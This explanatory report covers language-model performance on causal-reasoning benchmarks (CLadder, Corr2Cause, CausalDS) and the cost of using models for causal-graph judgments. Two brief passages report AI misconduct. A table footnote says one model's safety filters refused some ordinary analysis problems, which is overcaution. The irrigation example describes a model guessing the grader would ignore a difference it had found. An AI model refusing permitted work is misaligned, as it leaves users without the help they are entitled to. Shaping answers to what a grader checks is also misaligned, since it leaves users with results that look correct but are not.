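Another way to find out what a model relies on is to replace the variables' names with symbols. CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, suits this purpose because each question states the causal links and probabilities needed to calculate the answer. The calculation is the same whether the variables are called smoking and cancer or X₁ and X₂.

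In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the names with such placeholders and left everything else unchanged. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2% (guessing would score 50%). The drop was 21.3 percentage points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 for stories about smoking, subjects that were presumably common in the models' training data. When the original questions used made-up words, replacing them made almost no difference. Across nine larger models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.7 points.

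This is good evidence that the models were using what they had learned about vaccines and smoking instead of the numbers in the question. But Yu and Zhou required the models to answer without intermediate steps, which is a severe handicap on a question that takes several lines of arithmetic. They also found larger drops on two other benchmarks after replacing every noun. Those questions test common sense and supply no probabilities, so a person would also struggle to answer them without the original nouns.

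Models that reason step by step do much better. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026) reports CLadder scores mostly above 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a low of 69.7%. The study also examined the program that generates the questions and found three levels at which the answer follows from how a question was built, each offering a possible shortcut. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of causal reasoning than it appears.

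### Inference from stated correlations

Jin and colleagues removed background knowledge. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes their benchmark, Corr2Cause, which has more than 200,000 items. Each item states in words which variables are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every graph in the Markov equivalence class. For example, "X causes Y" is valid if the independences show that Y is a collider between X and Z, but not if they fit both chains and the fork.

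None of the 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested did well. GPT-4 had an F1 of 29%, compared with 20% for random guessing. A model trained on the task scored 95%, but this fell to 55% when the researchers paraphrased the questions, which suggests the model had learned the benchmark's phrasing.

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, repeated the test with models trained to reason before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 66% from a single prompt that explained the PC algorithm. Splitting the algorithm into four prompts raised F1 to 84%. In turn, the model worked out which variables are linked, found the colliders, oriented as many other links as possible, and checked the claim. The weakness that Jin and colleagues found was therefore largely a limitation of models that answered without working through the problem.

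Still, this skill adds little to what an analyst already has. Ordinary software can run the PC algorithm on a list of independences without mistakes, and when the graphs are equivalent, reasoning from the independences alone can't determine which one is right. A language model is more useful for recognizing that one of the equivalent graphs wrongly has rainfall causing clouds, which the PC algorithm can't do.

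### CausalDS

A real causal analysis requires an analyst to read a description, work out the causal structure, decide whether the data are sufficient to answer the question, and then either calculate the answer or decline to give one. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests these steps together.

Leban and colleagues build each problem from a causal graph that the agent never sees. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story that describes every arrow in the graph. Other checks compare the story with the graph. Software then generates data from equations that fit the graph. In many problems, it also replaces some variables with several noisy measurements and gives the true values for only a small share of the rows. The agent gets the story, the data and a computer without internet access. Because the problems are new, an agent can't have memorized the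 answers. They also changed the names and story while keeping the rest of the problem the same, and found that results were stable.

The experiments use two main measures. The *pass rate* is the share of exactly right answers to questions with a discrete answer, such as the sign of an effect. These questions include some where the effect is not identifiable and the right answer is to decline. For a numerical effect, the *error* is the distance between the estimate and the true effect, divided by one plus the size of the true effect. An estimate of 3.5 for a true effect of 3 has an error of 0.5/4 = 0.125.

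Twelve agents each took two exams three times. The "realistic" exam has 100 problems, in a mix that imitates published causal studies, and the harder exam has 200.

| Model | Pass rate, realistic | Pass rate, hard | Median error, hard | Instrument problems, realistic | Instrument problems, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% | 0.16 | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 69% | 0.44 | 76% | 82% |
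| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 65% | 0.23 | 55% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 84% | 0.14 | 45% | 83% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% | 0.12 | 41% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% | 0.13 | 48% | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 67% | 64% | 0.22 | 31% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% | 1.02 | 33% | 38% |

*Eight of the twelve agents. Claude Fable 5.1's score on the realistic exam includes some problems that its safety filters refused.*

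Every agent easily worked out the graph from the story. On the realistic exam, they recovered it perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. They differed much more in whether they recognized what they could conclude from the graph, especially when it contained an instrument.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and an unrecorded property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument because it affects erosion only by changing who irrigates. Suppose it persuades 40% of farms to irrigate, the other 60% never irrigate, and average erosion is 0.8 tons per hectare higher where farms are offered the subsidy. Irrigation then adds 0.8/0.4 = 2 tons per hectare on the farms that responded. The data contain no information about its effect on the other 60%, so the average effect over all farms is not identifiable. It would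 be 0.8 tons if irrigation added nothing on those farms, and 3.8 tons if it added 5.

Most agents concluded that the instrument did identify it. Kimi K2.6 worked out the difference between the two averages, then guessed that the grader would ignore it. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed a linear relation, which would make irrigation add the same amount everywhere, an assumption not stated in the story. An analyst who accepted that answer would rely on a causal assumption that nobody who knows the farms had made.

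Many agents made the opposite mistake when the treatment worked entirely through an unconfounded intermediate variable, like the tar in the smoking example. The effect can then be identified despite a hidden common cause, but the agents often detected that cause and declined to answer. On the hard exam, the pass rate for these problems averaged 41%, ranging from 4% for Gemma 4 26B to 87% for GPT-6 Astra.

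The agents were also overconfident in their estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time on both exams, and three-quarters of the intervals that missed it were centered about right but too narrow.

GPT-6 Astra's scores show that software can now do much of a causal analyst's technical work. The model used about 5,100 tokens (word fragments) per problem on the realistic exam, roughly a ninetieth as many as the agent that used the most. But the stories state the causal links, so CausalDS measures how well an agent uses domain input it has been given, not whether it could have supplied the links itself.

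### The cost of 190 judgments

Twenty variables form 190 pairs, and an expert who spends five minutes judging each pair needs about 16 hours. A language model can answer 190 short questions in minutes for very little money. Somebody still has to check the answers, and the user still bears the loss if a wrong one leads to a bad decision.

At the 2022 model's error rate of 16.5%, about 31 of the 190 judgments would be wrong. At 5% it would be nine or ten, and at 1% about two. Even at 1%, the chance that all 190 are right is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or 15%, if the errors are independent. Error rates may be higher on a graph, because the model must also recognize pairs with no arrow, whereas in the cause-effect pairs one variable always affects the other.

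An extension of the cost model compares these costs, again with invented figures. Suppose an expert costs $200 an hour and gets 2% of judgments wrong, and each uncorrected error costs the user $1,000 on average. A quick review takes the expert one minute per pair and catches 80% of the errors.

| Who makes the judgments | Errors left | Expert's time | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
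| Expert | 3.8 | $3,170 | $3,800 | $6,970 |
| Model, 16.5% wrong, no review | 31.4 | $0 | $31,350 | $31,350 |
| Model, 16.5% wrong, quick review | 6.3 | $630 | $6,270 | $6,900 |
| Model, 5% wrong, quick review | 1.9 | $630 | $1,900 | $2,530 |
| Model, 1% wrong, no review | 1.9 | $0 | $1,900 | $1,900 |

With the least accurate model and a quick review, the user pays $2,540 less for the expert's time than if the expert made every judgment, but loses $2,470 more from errors. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the user saves the same $2,540 and loses $1,900 less from errors, so the total cost is almost two-thirds lower than with the expert alone. If each error cost $10,000, the expert's time would hardly matter in any row.

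The last row is the cheapest, but a user can choose it only if they know that the model is wrong 1% of the time on this kind of problem. An expert could check a random sample of 30 pairs in two and a half hours. Even if all 30 were right, the 190 pairs could still contain up to 16 errors, at 95% confidence. Accuracy on held-out data can't replace this check, because it may not reveal a wrong causal direction.

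Some checks take almost no effort. Software can look for loops, such as X causing Y, Y causing Z and Z causing X. If the true graph had an arrow between every pair of variables, reversing any one arrow would create a loop in 171 of the 190 cases. The exceptions are the 19 pairs next to each other in the causal order. Most real graphs have far fewer arrows, so the test would miss more errors, and finding a loop doesn't identify which of its arrows is wrong.

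A user can also ask the same question several times and look for disagreement. GLM 5.3 got 82% of the realistic exam's discrete questions right at least once in three attempts, but only 65% right all three times. Repetition would therefore flag many doubtful answers, but not all of them, because agents can repeat the same error. Across the twelve agents in CausalDS, a reasoning error that occurred at least once on a problem occurred in all three attempts 36% of the time.

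For a single treatment effect, the expert only had to classify 18 variables, which takes an hour and a half. A model that got 16.5% of these wrong would make about three mistakes, and a single mistake can ruin the estimate. An expert would take as long to check all 18 carefully as to classify them, so for this common kind of analysis a language model saves little time unless the user can trust it without a full check.

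Asking several models is less of a safeguard than it seems, because they have learned from much of the same text and may all repeat its errors. A model trained only on text written before the HDL drug trials would probably have drawn an arrow from HDL to heart disease, as many drug developers did. A second model, or a cardiologist of the time, might well have drawn the same one.
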